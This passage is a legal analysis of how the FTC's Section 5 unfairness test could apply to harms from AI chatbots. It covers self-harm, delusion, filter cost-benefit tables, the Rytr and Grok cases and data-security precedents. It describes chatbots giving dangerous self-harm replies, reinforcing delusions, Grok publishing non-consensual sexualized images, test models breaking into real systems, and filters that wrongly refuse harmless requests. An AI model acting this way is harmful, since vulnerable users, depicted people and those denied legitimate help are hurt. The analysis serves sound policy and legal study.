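At a rate of one injury a year for every 13 million weekly users, 62 people would be injured in one year. That is about five times as many as Harvester's tractors were known to have killed or burned in four decades. OpenAI could still accurately say that nearly everyone uses ChatGPT without coming to harm.

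The result depends heavily on the two invented rates. This table shows the number of serious injuries a year under different assumptions.

| Chance that a vulnerable user gets a dangerous reply in a week | 1 in 100 such replies leads to injury | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6,240 | 624 | 62 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 624 | 62 | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 62 | 6 | Fewer than 1 |

A lawyer who showed a judge only the top left corner would repeat the FTC's mistake in the first Kochava complaint. The arithmetic does not show that those rates are probable, so the agency needs evidence for each of them.

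The best evidence on dangerous replies is in the developer's own records. OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and 91% of its replies met the company's standards, up from 77% for the earlier version. The remaining 9% can't be used to estimate how many dangerous replies 1.2 million people receive each week, because OpenAI deliberately chose conversations in which the model was likely to fail and warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A reply can also fall short of the company's standards without being dangerous.

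Clinicians who judged responses for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was bad only 71% to 77% of the time. The estimate of 1.2 million people is uncertain too, because the system that detects signs of suicidal intent flags some people by mistake and misses others. OpenAI said its estimates could change materially as its methods improve.

The same publication would still help the FTC. OpenAI estimated that its update had reduced substandard replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in actual use. If dangerous replies fell by the same proportion, an update would cut the 62 injuries in the example to about 22. The FTC could then argue that a developer that had such an update ready but delayed it for a year was responsible for the other 40 injuries. That accusation would be much more specific than one of selling an imperfect chatbot.

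OpenAI's figures also include many people outside the United States. Under the U.S. Code (2018), Section 5 can cover foreign commerce if the practice causes foreseeable injury in the United States or involves important conduct there. The FTC could argue that training and running ChatGPT in the United States is enough, but its case would be simpler if it counted only Americans.

### What studies can prove about cause

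The chance that a dangerous reply leads to an injury is the hardest number to estimate. Some people who discuss suicide with a chatbot would hurt themselves whatever it told them. Researchers can't ethically measure the effect of dangerous replies by giving them to randomly chosen suicidal people.

Case reports can show that a kind of injury is possible. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in the hospital. His doctors never saw the conversation, but they suspected that he had taken an answer about another use of bromide, such as cleaning, and applied it to food. The FTC could demand the conversation from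 OpenAI to check whether they were right.

Controlled studies separate cause from coincidence better, but only for factors that researchers assign at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voice versions, and to different types of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialized less with other people.

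The study does not prove that ChatGPT makes people lonely, though a plaintiff's lawyer might say it does. Participants decided how much to use the chatbot, so lonely people may have used it more, and the study had no group that went without a chatbot. It is better evidence about the effects of the voices and conversation topics, which the researchers assigned at random.

The FTC could also learn very little about rare injuries from a trial of this size. Even if none of the 981 people was seriously harmed, researchers could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 0.3%. Among 800 million users, a rate just under that limit would mean more than 2 million injuries.

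Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek care. Working alone, the language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using their usual methods.

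The trial is good evidence that a model's score on a medical test doesn't show how well it will help patients. It doesn't show that anyone was hurt, because the patients were fictional and the control group did no better. It also used models from 2024, so a developer would say that its current model is much better. The FTC would need to repeat the trial with the model people were using when they were injured.

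The agency can show that a model's replies injured consumers without identifying which ones, whereas an injured family has to show that the replies caused its own injury. Suppose researchers compare two large groups of similar users. Of every 100,000 who got dangerous replies, 200 seriously hurt themselves, compared with 150 of every 100,000 who got safe ones. If the groups really are alike, the dangerous replies caused 50 extra injuries per 100,000 users, though nobody can tell which of the 200 injuries those were.

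A family relying only on these figures would probably lose its lawsuit, because there is a 25% chance that the child would not have been injured without the chatbot's reply. The FTC has to show that the practice injures consumers or is likely to, and 50 extra serious injuries per 100,000 people would be strong evidence of that, even if the FTC couldn't show which injuries the chatbot caused.

Developers may already have data of this kind, because they sometimes give a new version of a model to a random share of users before releasing it to everyone. If one version gave more dangerous replies, investigators could check whether its users were more likely to mention self-harm in later conversations. This check would miss anyone who stopped using the chatbot, including people who had died. But it would be much better than looking for a change in national suicide statistics, where 62 additional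 injuries would be too few to detect.

### Self-harm, delusion and dependence

A suicide or a poisoning is serious enough to be a substantial injury, and International Harvester shows that the FTC doesn't need many such injuries to meet the test. Almost all of the argument will be about whether the chatbot caused the injury. The FTC's best cases will probably be ones where the chatbot supplied something the user lacked, such as a method of suicide or a false assurance that a dose was safe. A transcript in which the chatbot agrees that life is hopeless may be just as disturbing, but it is weaker evidence that the user would otherwise have been unharmed.

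Delusions are harder to classify. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people at the time, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A developer might argue that a user's beliefs are the kind of subjective harm that the FTC said would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. This argument should be weak when the user becomes ill, because the FTC was declining to protect viewers from offensive advertisements, while psychosis can put someone in the hospital.

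OpenAI's figure of 560,000 people doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because some of them would have had symptoms without it. To show injury, the FTC would need evidence that the chatbot caused a delusion or made one worse, perhaps by repeatedly agreeing with a user who believed that someone was stealing his thoughts.

Emotional dependence is the weakest of these three claims. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, show potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT, though some of them may also be in the other groups. The FTC doesn't treat attachment to a television series or a video game as an injury. It would have a much stronger case if it could show that users had dropped out of school, lost jobs or spent more than they could afford on a companion chatbot designed to make leaving difficult.

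The Kochava case may give the FTC more room to treat intangible harms as substantial injuries. According to MediaPost's *Kochava Must Face FTC Privacy Charges, Judge Confirms*, the judge held that an invasion of privacy can be a substantial injury in itself, and in a later ruling reasoned that Congress could have limited the law to tangible injuries if it had wanted to. Douglas Meal, a law professor who had represented the medical laboratory LabMD against the FTC, criticizes the Kochava rulings in *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024). He argues that an intangible privacy harm can't be a substantial injury on its own.

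The history of the test gives Meal's view some support, since Congress adopted the test from an agency that had said it would generally ignore subjective harm. But Congress didn't put that exclusion into the statute. Even if the judge was right, the law has long protected privacy, and no similar body of law prohibits making someone fond of a chatbot. The FTC would be unwise to base its first unfairness case against a developer on dependence alone.

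### Bad advice and false accusations

Wrong medical or financial advice injures people only if they act on it. If a chatbot tells 10,000 users to double a dose of medicine and 9,990 check with a pharmacist first, the FTC can point to only ten possible injuries. It might still argue that the advice created a significant risk of harm, especially if the error could be fatal.

Financial losses are easier to prove. Bank records show what a user did after getting the advice and how much it cost. The FTC can also add up small losses, as in the example of the misstated tax rule. But it couldn't simply multiply the number of users by the size of the error, since some users would have made the same mistake without the chatbot.

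Defamation by a chatbot often injures someone who has never used it. In a Georgia case, ChatGPT gave a journalist a false statement that someone had accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist didn't believe it, and Walters admitted that he had lost no money. OpenAI won the case in May 2025. The FTC would also have trouble proving substantial injury on those facts.

The outcome could be different if a chatbot repeatedly told people that a plumber was a convicted thief and the plumber lost customers. The developer could object that 45(n) protects consumers and that the plumber isn't one of its customers. But Kochava didn't deal directly with most of the people whose location data it sold, and the judge still treated them as consumers. A court might be less willing to treat the plumber as a consumer, since lost business looks more like a commercial dispute between two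 companies.

### Contributing to a catastrophe

A model that helped someone build a biological weapon could injure more people than all these other harms combined, but it is hard to show that this is likely. Suppose experts estimate that releasing a particular model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that would injure 100,000 people. That averages ten injuries a year, nearly as many as Harvester's tractors were known to have caused in total.

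The average doesn't show how unlikely the injury is. In any given year there is a 99.99% chance that the model injures nobody, so a developer would argue that it isn't "likely to cause" injury. The FTC would reply that a small chance of a vast disaster is still a significant risk of concrete harm. Neither the D-Link judge nor the Kochava judge had to decide how small a probability is enough when the possible harm is enormous, but both made clear that the agency can't ignore probability.

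The Harvester decision suggests how the FTC might estimate the likelihood of injury. The agency used accident rates because it had 40 years of experience with the tractors, but it said that without such experience it would turn to the best indirect evidence available. For an AI model, that could include tests of whether the model helps beginners complete dangerous laboratory tasks, or records of users who had tried to get such help. Even with that evidence, experts' estimates of the chance of an attack could differ by a factor of 100.

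The FTC would have a stronger case about cyberattacks. In 2026, models under test broke into the systems of real organizations, so the agency wouldn't have to rely on what attackers "could" do, as it did against D-Link. It could point to incidents at several developers as evidence that another developer's similar tests were likely to cause harm. It would still have to show how the break-ins hurt consumers, which would be much easier if a model had exposed people's personal data or shut down a service they depended on.

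## Avoidable harm, offsetting benefits and misuse by others

A chatbot's answer isn't necessarily unfair under Section 5 of the FTC Act, even if it causes someone's death. The FTC must also show that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided the injury and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Developers can argue on the first point that the user ignored a warning, and on the second that a safer chatbot would refuse so many requests that it would be useless to everyone else.

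### Who could have avoided the harm

In its 1980 Unfairness Statement, the FTC said that it normally relies on consumers to compare products and reject bad ones, and doesn't second-guess their choices. It steps in when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice, for example by withholding information that buyers need. The agency conceded that people could avoid almost any injury by hiring experts to test every product first, but it doesn't expect this of them because few could afford it.

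An adult who ignored a clear warning has the weakest case that the harm was unavoidable. If a chatbot tells a user that it sometimes gets drug interactions wrong, and a pharmacist would answer the same question for free, the developer can fairly argue that the user could have avoided being poisoned. A vague warning helps the developer much less. The farmers in Harvester could have prevented every burn by leaving the cap on a hot fuel tank, but the Commission excused them because they didn't know the danger.

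Where the company puts the warning also matters. In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million to settle a case about purchases in children's games. After a parent entered a password, Apple let the child keep buying things for 15 minutes without asking for it again, and tens of thousands of parents complained about the charges. Ramirez and Brill (2014), in *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill*, wrote that parents can't protect themselves from a practice they don't know about. Apple had disclosed the 15-minute window in its terms and conditions, where many chatbot warnings also appear, but the two commissioners didn't consider that adequate notice.

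When the user is a child, much of the argument about avoidable harm concerns what the parents could have done. When the FTC sued Amazon over children's unauthorized in-app charges, Amazon argued that parents could have turned on parental controls or asked for refunds. A federal court rejected both arguments, according to Mondaq's *Amazon Found Liable for Billing Parents for Children's Unauthorized In-App Charges*. The court thought parents had no reason to expect charges in apps labeled "FREE", and it counted the time they spent seeking refunds as a further injury. A chatbot developer could make a better argument if it told parents about the specific danger and showed them the controls when they set up the account, but this wouldn't help a parent whose child had opened an account in secret.

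A person in crisis may read a warning and be unable to act on it. The FTC says that undue influence over highly susceptible people may be an unfair practice, and gives the example of a seller promoting fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. In that case it banned the advertisements instead of requiring fuller disclosure, partly because the patients were so vulnerable. But it said it would use this power only against practices that resemble coercion and cause significant injury. A chatbot that urges a suicidal user not to tell anyone comes much closer to that description than one that doesn't mention a helpline.

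The developer's position is strongest against an adult who deliberately defeats its safeguards. If someone spends an evening inventing ways around a chatbot's refusals, the FTC would struggle to call that person's own injury unavoidable. But a developer shouldn't be able to treat every rephrased question as a deliberate attempt to defeat its safeguards. If a suicidal 15-year-old gets a dangerous answer by adding that it's for a story, the effort was trivial and the user was both a child and in crisis. The FTC's cases about tractors and app stores are little help in deciding how much effort is enough, since users in the Apple case didn't have to trick the password prompt.

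People who have never used a product can rarely avoid harm from it. If a stranger uses a chatbot to write a convincing scam email, the recipient has no warning to read and no settings to change. Rather than argue that the injury was avoidable, the developer would have to argue that it didn't cause the injury or that the product's benefits outweigh the harm.

### Weighing the safeguard, not the chatbot

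The FTC weighs injuries against the benefits of the practice that caused them, not against all the benefits of the product. Ohlhausen (2015), in *Weigh the Label, Not the Tractor*, points out that in the Harvester case the Commission compared the burns with the $2.8 million the company had saved by not warning customers sooner, and didn't count the value of 1.3 million tractors to the farmers who drove them. If the agency had to count everything a popular chatbot does for its users, a few dozen injuries would almost never outweigh the benefits.

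Ohlhausen, then a commissioner, had voted for the Apple settlement on the same reasoning. The 15-minute window was convenient, and the FTC let Apple keep it. The agency objected only to Apple's failure to tell parents about it. Ramirez and Brill thought Apple could have fixed this by adding a few words to an existing prompt. They added that the FTC doesn't expect companies to foresee everything that might go wrong with a complicated product, but Apple had received many complaints and still hadn't explained the window.

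Commissioner Wright dissented. He compared the complaints with roughly 50 billion app downloads, and the losses with Apple's total sales, and concluded that the harm was tiny. Ramirez and Brill answered that a vast user base doesn't give a company a "license to injure large numbers of consumers". Their argument is stronger, because Wright's approach would let a company injure more people without breaking the law by selling more products.

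Wright also estimated that the lack of a notice from Apple had harmed 0.08% of users, so a notice would be worthwhile only if it cost everyone else less than a penny per transaction, or about 1.5 seconds of their time. Ohlhausen objected that he had divided the value of unauthorized purchases, which cost at most $99 each, by the value of phones and tablets that cost hundreds. Dividing by App Store sales instead gives 4.6%, which raises the acceptable cost to 58 cents, or about a minute and a half. A chatbot developer could similarly make the injuries its product causes look rare by dividing them by all conversations instead of only those about medicines or self-harm.

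The FTC doesn't have to quantify every harm and benefit. A 1993 Senate report on the amendment that became 45(n) said this would sometimes be impossible, but that the agency should gather and consider reasonably available evidence. In the Unfairness Statement, the FTC also commits to considering a remedy's wider burdens, such as weaker incentives to innovate. For a chatbot safeguard, the largest burden may be that it wrongly refuses harmless requests.

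### What a filter would cost

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot about medicines each year. One in 10,000 conversations contains a dangerous answer, and one in 200 of those answers leads to a serious poisoning, for a total of 50 poisonings a year. The developer could add a filter that blocks 80% of the dangerous answers, which would prevent 40 of these poisonings.

The filter costs a cent per conversation, or $1 million a year. It also blocks 1% of harmless answers, so about a million users have to look elsewhere. If each loses five minutes, valued at $30 an hour, the wrong refusals cost another $2.5 million. Leaving the filter out saves the developer and its users $3.5 million a year but allows 40 more people to be poisoned, a saving of $87,500 per poisoning. Federal agencies value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so if even one of the 40 died, the FTC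 could easily show that the harm outweighed the saving.

The answer changes if the filter is too strict. The next table assumes that one wrong refusal in 100,000 leads to a serious injury. For example, a parent might ask whether a child has swallowed too much of something, get no answer, and wait too long to call a doctor.

| Safeguard | Poisonings prevented | Wrong refusals | Annual cost | Net injuries prevented |
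|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks 80% of dangerous answers and 1% of harmless ones | 40 | 1 million | $3.5 million | 30 |
| Stricter filter that blocks 90% and 10% | 45 | 10 million | $26 million | −55 |
| Refusing every question about medicines | 50 | 100 million | $250 million | −950 |

At these invented rates, the FTC could reasonably call it unfair to sell the chatbot without the milder filter, but the stricter filter would injure more people than it saved. To tell whether a filter prevents more injuries than it causes, investigators would need the developer's records of both dangerous answers and wrongly refused requests. They would also need to know what people do after a refusal, which the developer may never have studied.

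Much also depends on how the FTC describes the practice. If the practice is answering questions about medicines without a filter, the developer can count as benefits only what it and its users save by not having one. If the practice is releasing the model at all, everything useful the model does counts, and the agency would probably lose. In the Harvester and Apple cases, the companies omitted a warning, which is easy to separate from a tractor or an app store. Refusals trained into a model are harder to separate, because the same training may change its other answers. Ohlhausen argues that the ordinary test already covers product design, so the FTC would not need a special rule, but it would need evidence of how the model would have behaved with the safeguard.

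### A website that printed checks for thieves

The leading case on harm done by a product's users concerns Qchex, a website that from 2000 to 2006 let registered users create checks and send them by mail or email. To open an account, a user needed only a name, an email address and bank account details, which thieves could easily get. Qchex froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 checks worth over $402 million, more than half the value of all checks drawn through the site.

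In *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.* (McKeown, 2010), Qchex argued that only its users created checks, since the software did nothing until someone entered a name and an amount. The Ninth Circuit replied that by this logic a publisher doesn't create books, because authors supply the words. The court held the company liable for its own conduct in creating and delivering checks without verifying that the user controlled the account. It took no position on whether Section 5 also covers aiding and abetting someone else's fraud.

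The FTC had to prove that the fraud was a predictable consequence of Qchex's practices, not that the company knew about each theft. Qchex's president had testified that the company expected fraudulent use from the beginning.

Neovi also shows how the rest of the unfairness test applies to practices that harm outsiders. The victims, who included Goldman Sachs and the FTC itself, couldn't reasonably have avoided the thefts. Some account holders probably never noticed the missing money, and others had to spend time and effort getting it back from their banks. The benefits were slight because large banks offered the same service more cheaply and securely.

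Qchex also had a safeguard available. In 2005 it began depositing between 3 and 20 cents in a new user's bank account and asking the user to report the amount, but it didn't apply this test to emailed payments or to many existing users. The court's injunction barred the owners from creating checks for customers without proper verification, but didn't ban them from the business.

Qchex argued that its victims' bank details had already leaked, so they would have had to protect their accounts anyway. The court answered that a company that helps cause an injury can't excuse itself by saying that someone else would have caused it anyway. AI developers make a similar argument when they say that a user could have found the same bomb-making instructions with a search engine. Under Neovi that isn't a complete defense, but if the model added nothing, the FTC would have trouble showing that it helped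 cause the injury.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wells*, the Ninth Circuit applied *Neovi* to a payment processor who had received immediate reports of fraud and seen customers reverse charges at 10 to 20 times the rates generally permitted. Misuse on that scale is easy to notice, but scams are probably a very small share of a general-purpose chatbot's conversations, and the rest have real value. *Neovi* is therefore a better precedent against a single feature that people mostly abuse than against a whole model.

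### The Rytr case

In 2024 the FTC thought Rytr's AI writing service had such a feature. The service had 43 templates for emails, blog posts and other texts, and one was for reviews. The FTC's *In the Matter of Rytr LLC* describes a session in which a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The tool produced a review in the voice of a thrilled dog owner who said their pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat.

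Subscribers could generate unlimited reviews for $29 a month. The complaint alleges that 24 subscribers each generated more than 10,000. One generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services, and another generated 39,200 in a month for "replica" designer handbags and watches.

The FTC's main theory was means and instrumentalities, under which a company is liable for supplying others with the tool they use to deceive. The theory goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case against Winsted Hosiery, which had falsely labeled its clothing as wool. The retailers who bought the clothing knew the truth, but the Court held the company responsible for giving them the means to defraud shoppers. In a second count, the FTC alleged that offering the review tool was unfair.

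The three commissioners in the majority alleged that Rytr's review tool had "no or de minimis" legitimate use. It invented details the user hadn't supplied, so its reviews would almost certainly be false if the user posted them. Shoppers couldn't tell these reviews from real ones and would waste money, and honest businesses would lose sales. Consumer Reports (2024) supported the case, arguing that fraud was by far the most likely use of a tool designed this way. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any AI service that generates reviews or testimonials.

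Two commissioners dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that the majority's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors. He compared the tool with the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court found did not violate copyright law because people could use it lawfully. Ferguson accepted that someone who sells a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses can be liable, but only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it to violate Section 5. He also thought the case raised free speech problems.

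*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) concentrated on the unfairness count. Holyoak argued that the FTC was speculating about the injury because it hadn't identified a single posted review. She also said it had ignored Rytr's value as a drafting aid. A dog owner who read a draft shampoo review that mentioned shedding might remember that the shampoo had made the shedding worse, and write a more useful review. She thought that even if Rytr had broken the law, a ban on the whole service went too far.

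The Commission approved the final order over their dissents in December 2024. A year later, Ferguson was chairman, and he and Commissioner Meador were the only members left to vote. They voted 2–0 to set the order aside after the review that the White House's AI Action Plan required.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* keeps the means-and-instrumentalities theory but finds that the complaint didn't satisfy it. The agency said the theory can apply when a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, when a product is inherently deceptive, or when the supplier knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to violate Section 5. Rytr hadn't written its customers' marketing, and its tool could draft honest reviews. The complaint also never alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that subscribers were using the reviews to deceive anyone. The order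 largely follows Holyoak on unfairness.

The order's most persuasive point is the missing evidence. FTC staff had samples of Rytr's output and could have searched shopping sites for matching text, but the complaint doesn't cite a single published review. The order is less persuasive as a defense of Rytr. A subscriber who generates 39,200 reviews in a month, or more than 1,200 a day, can't have tried that many handbags, and Rytr's own records showed those numbers. A narrower complaint, alleging that the company saw the numbers and kept serving those subscribers, might have satisfied even Ferguson's test.

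The order doesn't mention Neovi, where the court required only that the fraud be predictable. But the FTC had proved enormous losses in Neovi and none in Rytr's case. No one argued against the 2025 decision, since Rytr welcomed the end of the ban, so it is about as weak a legal authority as the settlement it replaced.

Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets the decision as a shift in enforcement from the AI tool to the person who posts the fake review. The FTC has sent companies letters about its 2024 rule against fake reviews. The rule is easier to enforce against a business that buys reviews in bulk than against thousands of anonymous accounts. The tool's developer may be the only company that can connect those accounts.

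### Sexual images made with Grok

The FTC had no proof that anyone had posted a fake review from Rytr, but millions of people could see the misuse of Grok, xAI's chatbot. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X, the social network xAI owns, asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the altered pictures in public replies. Many showed women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and some showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, but it didn't determine how many showed real people who hadn't consented.

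On January 9, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which made users easier to identify but also meant the company was charging for the feature. California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14. The same day, xAI said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. California then sent a cease-and-desist letter, and 35 attorneys general wrote jointly to the company. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations of X.

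Ferguson's objections to the Rytr case would have much less force here. Rytr produced drafts that users had to copy and post themselves, whereas Grok published the pictures, much as Qchex printed and mailed the checks. After the first days of press coverage, xAI could hardly say it had no reason to know about them. The women in the pictures could have avoided the harm only by never letting anyone post a photograph of them. A block on undressing real people would wrongly stop some requests, perhaps from a swimwear seller editing a model's picture with her permission, but that loss is small.

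The means and instrumentalities theory would still fit poorly, because it requires the user to have violated Section 5. Someone who makes a fake nude of a former girlfriend is usually not engaged in commerce and may not be trying to deceive anyone. The FTC would do better to allege, as in Neovi, that the company's own practice was unfair. It would then have to persuade a court that humiliation and loss of privacy are substantial injuries, although some victims could also show lost work or the cost of moving.

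The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, avoids that argument for the images it covers. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required platforms built around users' posts to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The FTC can seek civil penalties for a platform's first violation, which it usually can't do under Section 5 alone.

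The Act would have covered only part of what happened in January, even if the removal duty had already been in force. It defines intimate images by nudity or sexually explicit conduct, so it doesn't cover most of the bikini pictures. X has to remove images that users report, but an image generator with no public forum probably has no such duty. The Act also doesn't prohibit selling a tool that makes these images. A platform could comply by deleting each reported picture within 48 hours while its chatbot kept making new ones, and the FTC would need an unfairness case to stop that.

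## How data security cases created a duty of reasonable care

To win an unfairness case over a chatbot's outputs, the FTC would have to explain what a careful developer would have done instead, and no federal statute sets that standard. The agency faced a similar gap in data security around 2000. Congress had passed laws on data held by financial companies and children's websites, but no general law required companies to protect their customers' information. Over the next 15 years, the FTC used Section 5 to hold companies to a standard of "reasonable" security, almost entirely through settlements.

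### Promises about security

Eli Lilly, which makes the antidepressant Prozac, ran a service that emailed people reminders about their medication. In June 2001 an employee wrote a program to tell subscribers that the service was ending. The program listed all 669 addresses in the "To:" line, so each subscriber could see everyone else's.

Lilly's privacy policies said that it respected visitors' privacy and had security measures in place, though Lilly had never promised that such a mistake was impossible. *In the Matter of Eli Lilly and Company* (2002) treated these statements as an implied claim that Lilly took appropriate steps to protect personal information. The FTC alleged that the claim was false because Lilly hadn't trained its employees properly and had given the job to someone who had never created or tested such a program. No experienced colleague reviewed the program, and nobody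 tested it inside the company first.

This interpretation made Lilly's procedures, rather than the email, the main issue. A company that trains its staff and tests its software may have kept its promise even if an accident happens, while careless procedures break the promise even before anything goes wrong.

The FTC applied that reasoning to Microsoft three months later. Microsoft's Passport service stored sign-in details and, for some users, credit card numbers. The company told users that "powerful online security" protected their accounts, but the FTC alleged that it hadn't taken reasonable measures to protect the information. The FTC also disputed Microsoft's claim that buying through Passport's wallet feature was safer than buying from the same site without it, alleging that for most people it was no safer.

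The FTC had found the potential for breaches but no actual ones, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Cuts Passport Deal With FTC*. "Even absent known security breaches, we will not wait to act," said Timothy Muris, then the agency's chairman.

The Passport case depended on what Microsoft had claimed. When the FTC later argued in the D-Link case that weak security was unfair in itself, a judge dismissed the claim because the agency hadn't identified any victims.

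### A security case without a promise

BJ's Wholesale Club had about 150 stores and 8 million members. In late 2003 and early 2004, banks noticed that criminals were using counterfeit copies of cards customers had used at BJ's. The fraudulent purchases totaled several million dollars, and banks had to cancel and reissue thousands of cards.

The FTC's *In the Matter of BJ's Wholesale Club, Inc* (2005) lists five failures. BJ's didn't encrypt the card data and stored it in files that anyone could open with a commonly known default password. It didn't use readily available measures to limit wireless access to its network, and did too little to detect intruders. It also broke the banks' rules by keeping the data for up to 30 days when it no longer needed to.

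The FTC alleged only that BJ's poor security was unfair, not that the company had deceived anyone. Kelley Drye's *FTC Settles Landmark Data Security Breach Case* describes this as the first FTC case to rest solely on a failure to protect personal data. The facts fit the three-part unfairness test well. Customers had lost access to their money and credit, they couldn't inspect the store's network before paying, and BJ's gained little by leaving a default password in place.

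On the day the FTC announced the settlement, its chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, told a Senate committee that companies had a much broader duty. According to Arnold & Porter's *Recent FTC Enforcement Activity and Congressional Testimony* (2005), she said that Section 5 requires every company with sensitive data to have procedures for securing it if failing to do so is likely to cause substantial injury. No court had yet approved that interpretation.

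*FTC Settles Another Case for Failure to Use Reasonable Security* (2005), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objected that it wasn't clear what BJ's had done wrong "except get caught", or how its practices differed from those of other retailers. The FTC had charged that five practices were unreasonable "taken together", a phrase it would use in many later cases. A retailer that had fixed three of the five couldn't tell from the complaint whether it was safe from prosecution.

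The FTC had a good reason to judge the failures together, because one security measure can make up for the lack of another. If a store encrypts its card data, an intruder who gets in through the wireless network will find little to steal. But this approach makes it hard for a company to learn the minimum security it must have.

### Settlements as a kind of common law

The FTC had brought more than 50 data security cases by August 2015, according to *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Nearly all the companies settled, so judges had said very little about what security Section 5 requires.

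The law professors Solove and Hartzog (2014) argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* that the FTC's settlements worked much like common law, the body of rules that judges build case by case. Lawyers compared each new complaint with what their clients were doing and advised them accordingly. The FTC was fairly consistent across cases, so lawyers could predict what it would object to. Over time, general promises of security came to require specific measures, such as encrypting sensitive data and changing default passwords.

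Practicing lawyers treated the settlements this way. Orrick's *Third Circuit to Wyndham Part I* (2015) told companies to adapt their security programs to the FTC's consent decrees and guidelines because those documents outlined "the contours of reasonableness".

The objection is that a settlement isn't precedent. In a common law case, a judge hears both sides and explains the decision, and a higher court can correct it. None of that happens in a settlement, and the FTC can later change its mind, as it did about Rytr. Since the public rarely learns why the FTC dropped an investigation, lawyers can see which security programs it found inadequate but not which ones it found good enough.

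Solove and Hartzog were right that companies look to the FTC's complaints for guidance, and the critics are right that those complaints do not bind a judge. Reading them can help a developer stay out of trouble, but if the FTC sues, the developer can ask the court to give them no weight.

### Wyndham and fair notice

The hotel company Wyndham was one of the few to fight the FTC's charges. It licensed its name to about 90 hotels, whose computers connected to its network. In April 2008 hackers broke into the network of a hotel in Phoenix, got into an administrator's account on Wyndham's network by guessing login details, and took data on more than 500,000 accounts. They returned in March 2009 and stole card details for about 50,000 people. In late 2009 they stole another 69,000 customers' details. The FTC put the fraud losses at $10.6 million or more.

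According to the FTC, Wyndham's defenses were poor. At least one hotel's system used the manufacturer's name, "micros", as both user ID and password. Some hotels stored card numbers in readable text. Wyndham didn't check its network for the malware from the first attack, so the hackers used it again in the second. Wyndham didn't notice the second attack for two months, until customers complained about fraudulent charges.

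In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), Wyndham argued that a business doesn't treat its customers unfairly when it is the victim of a crime. It also argued that if Section 5 covered hacking, the FTC could sue supermarkets that were sloppy about sweeping up banana peels. The Third Circuit replied that a supermarket that left out so many peels that 619,000 customers fell would hardly deserve immunity. It also noted that a company can be liable for harm it should have foreseen, even if a criminal was the more direct cause.

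Wyndham's better argument was that it lacked fair notice. Constitutional due process bars the government from punishing people under a law too unclear for them to know what it prohibits. The FTC had never issued a rule on general data security, so Wyndham said it couldn't have known which measures the agency required. It claimed a right to know them with "ascertainable certainty".

Courts apply that demanding test in some cases, usually when they defer to an agency's interpretation of the law. An agency may choose any reasonable interpretation and change it after an election, so companies need clearer warning. But Wyndham had argued, seven times by the court's count, that the FTC had no interpretation of Section 5 on cybersecurity that deserved deference. The judges accepted this, which meant they had to interpret the statute themselves and Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what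 the statute meant. A civil law on business conduct fails that standard only if it is so vague that it is "no rule or standard at all".

Section 5 met the standard easily. The court said the unfairness test requires companies to weigh the probability and size of the harm to consumers against the cost of better security. Suppose a hotel chain has a 10% chance each year of a breach that would cost its customers $10 million, for an expected loss of $1 million a year. A $200,000 firewall that halves the risk would save customers an expected $500,000 a year, so the company would struggle to justify going without it. The company could more easily justify going without a $1 million monitoring system that has the same effect.

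After a breach, if the company hasn't fixed the weakness, the chance of another may be 50%, so the $1 million system would now save $2.5 million on average. The court reasoned similarly that after the second attack, it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham that a judge might find its security inadequate.

The court also thought the FTC's earlier publications offered Wyndham some guidance. In 2007 the agency had issued a security guide for businesses that advised against many of Wyndham's practices. In 2006 it had accused CardSystems, a payment processor, of five failures that closely matched the allegations against Wyndham. The judges agreed with Wyndham that consent orders offer little guidance, since the companies that sign them admit no liability and the orders mostly concern future conduct. The FTC's complaints were more useful because they showed which practices the commissioners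 considered unfair.

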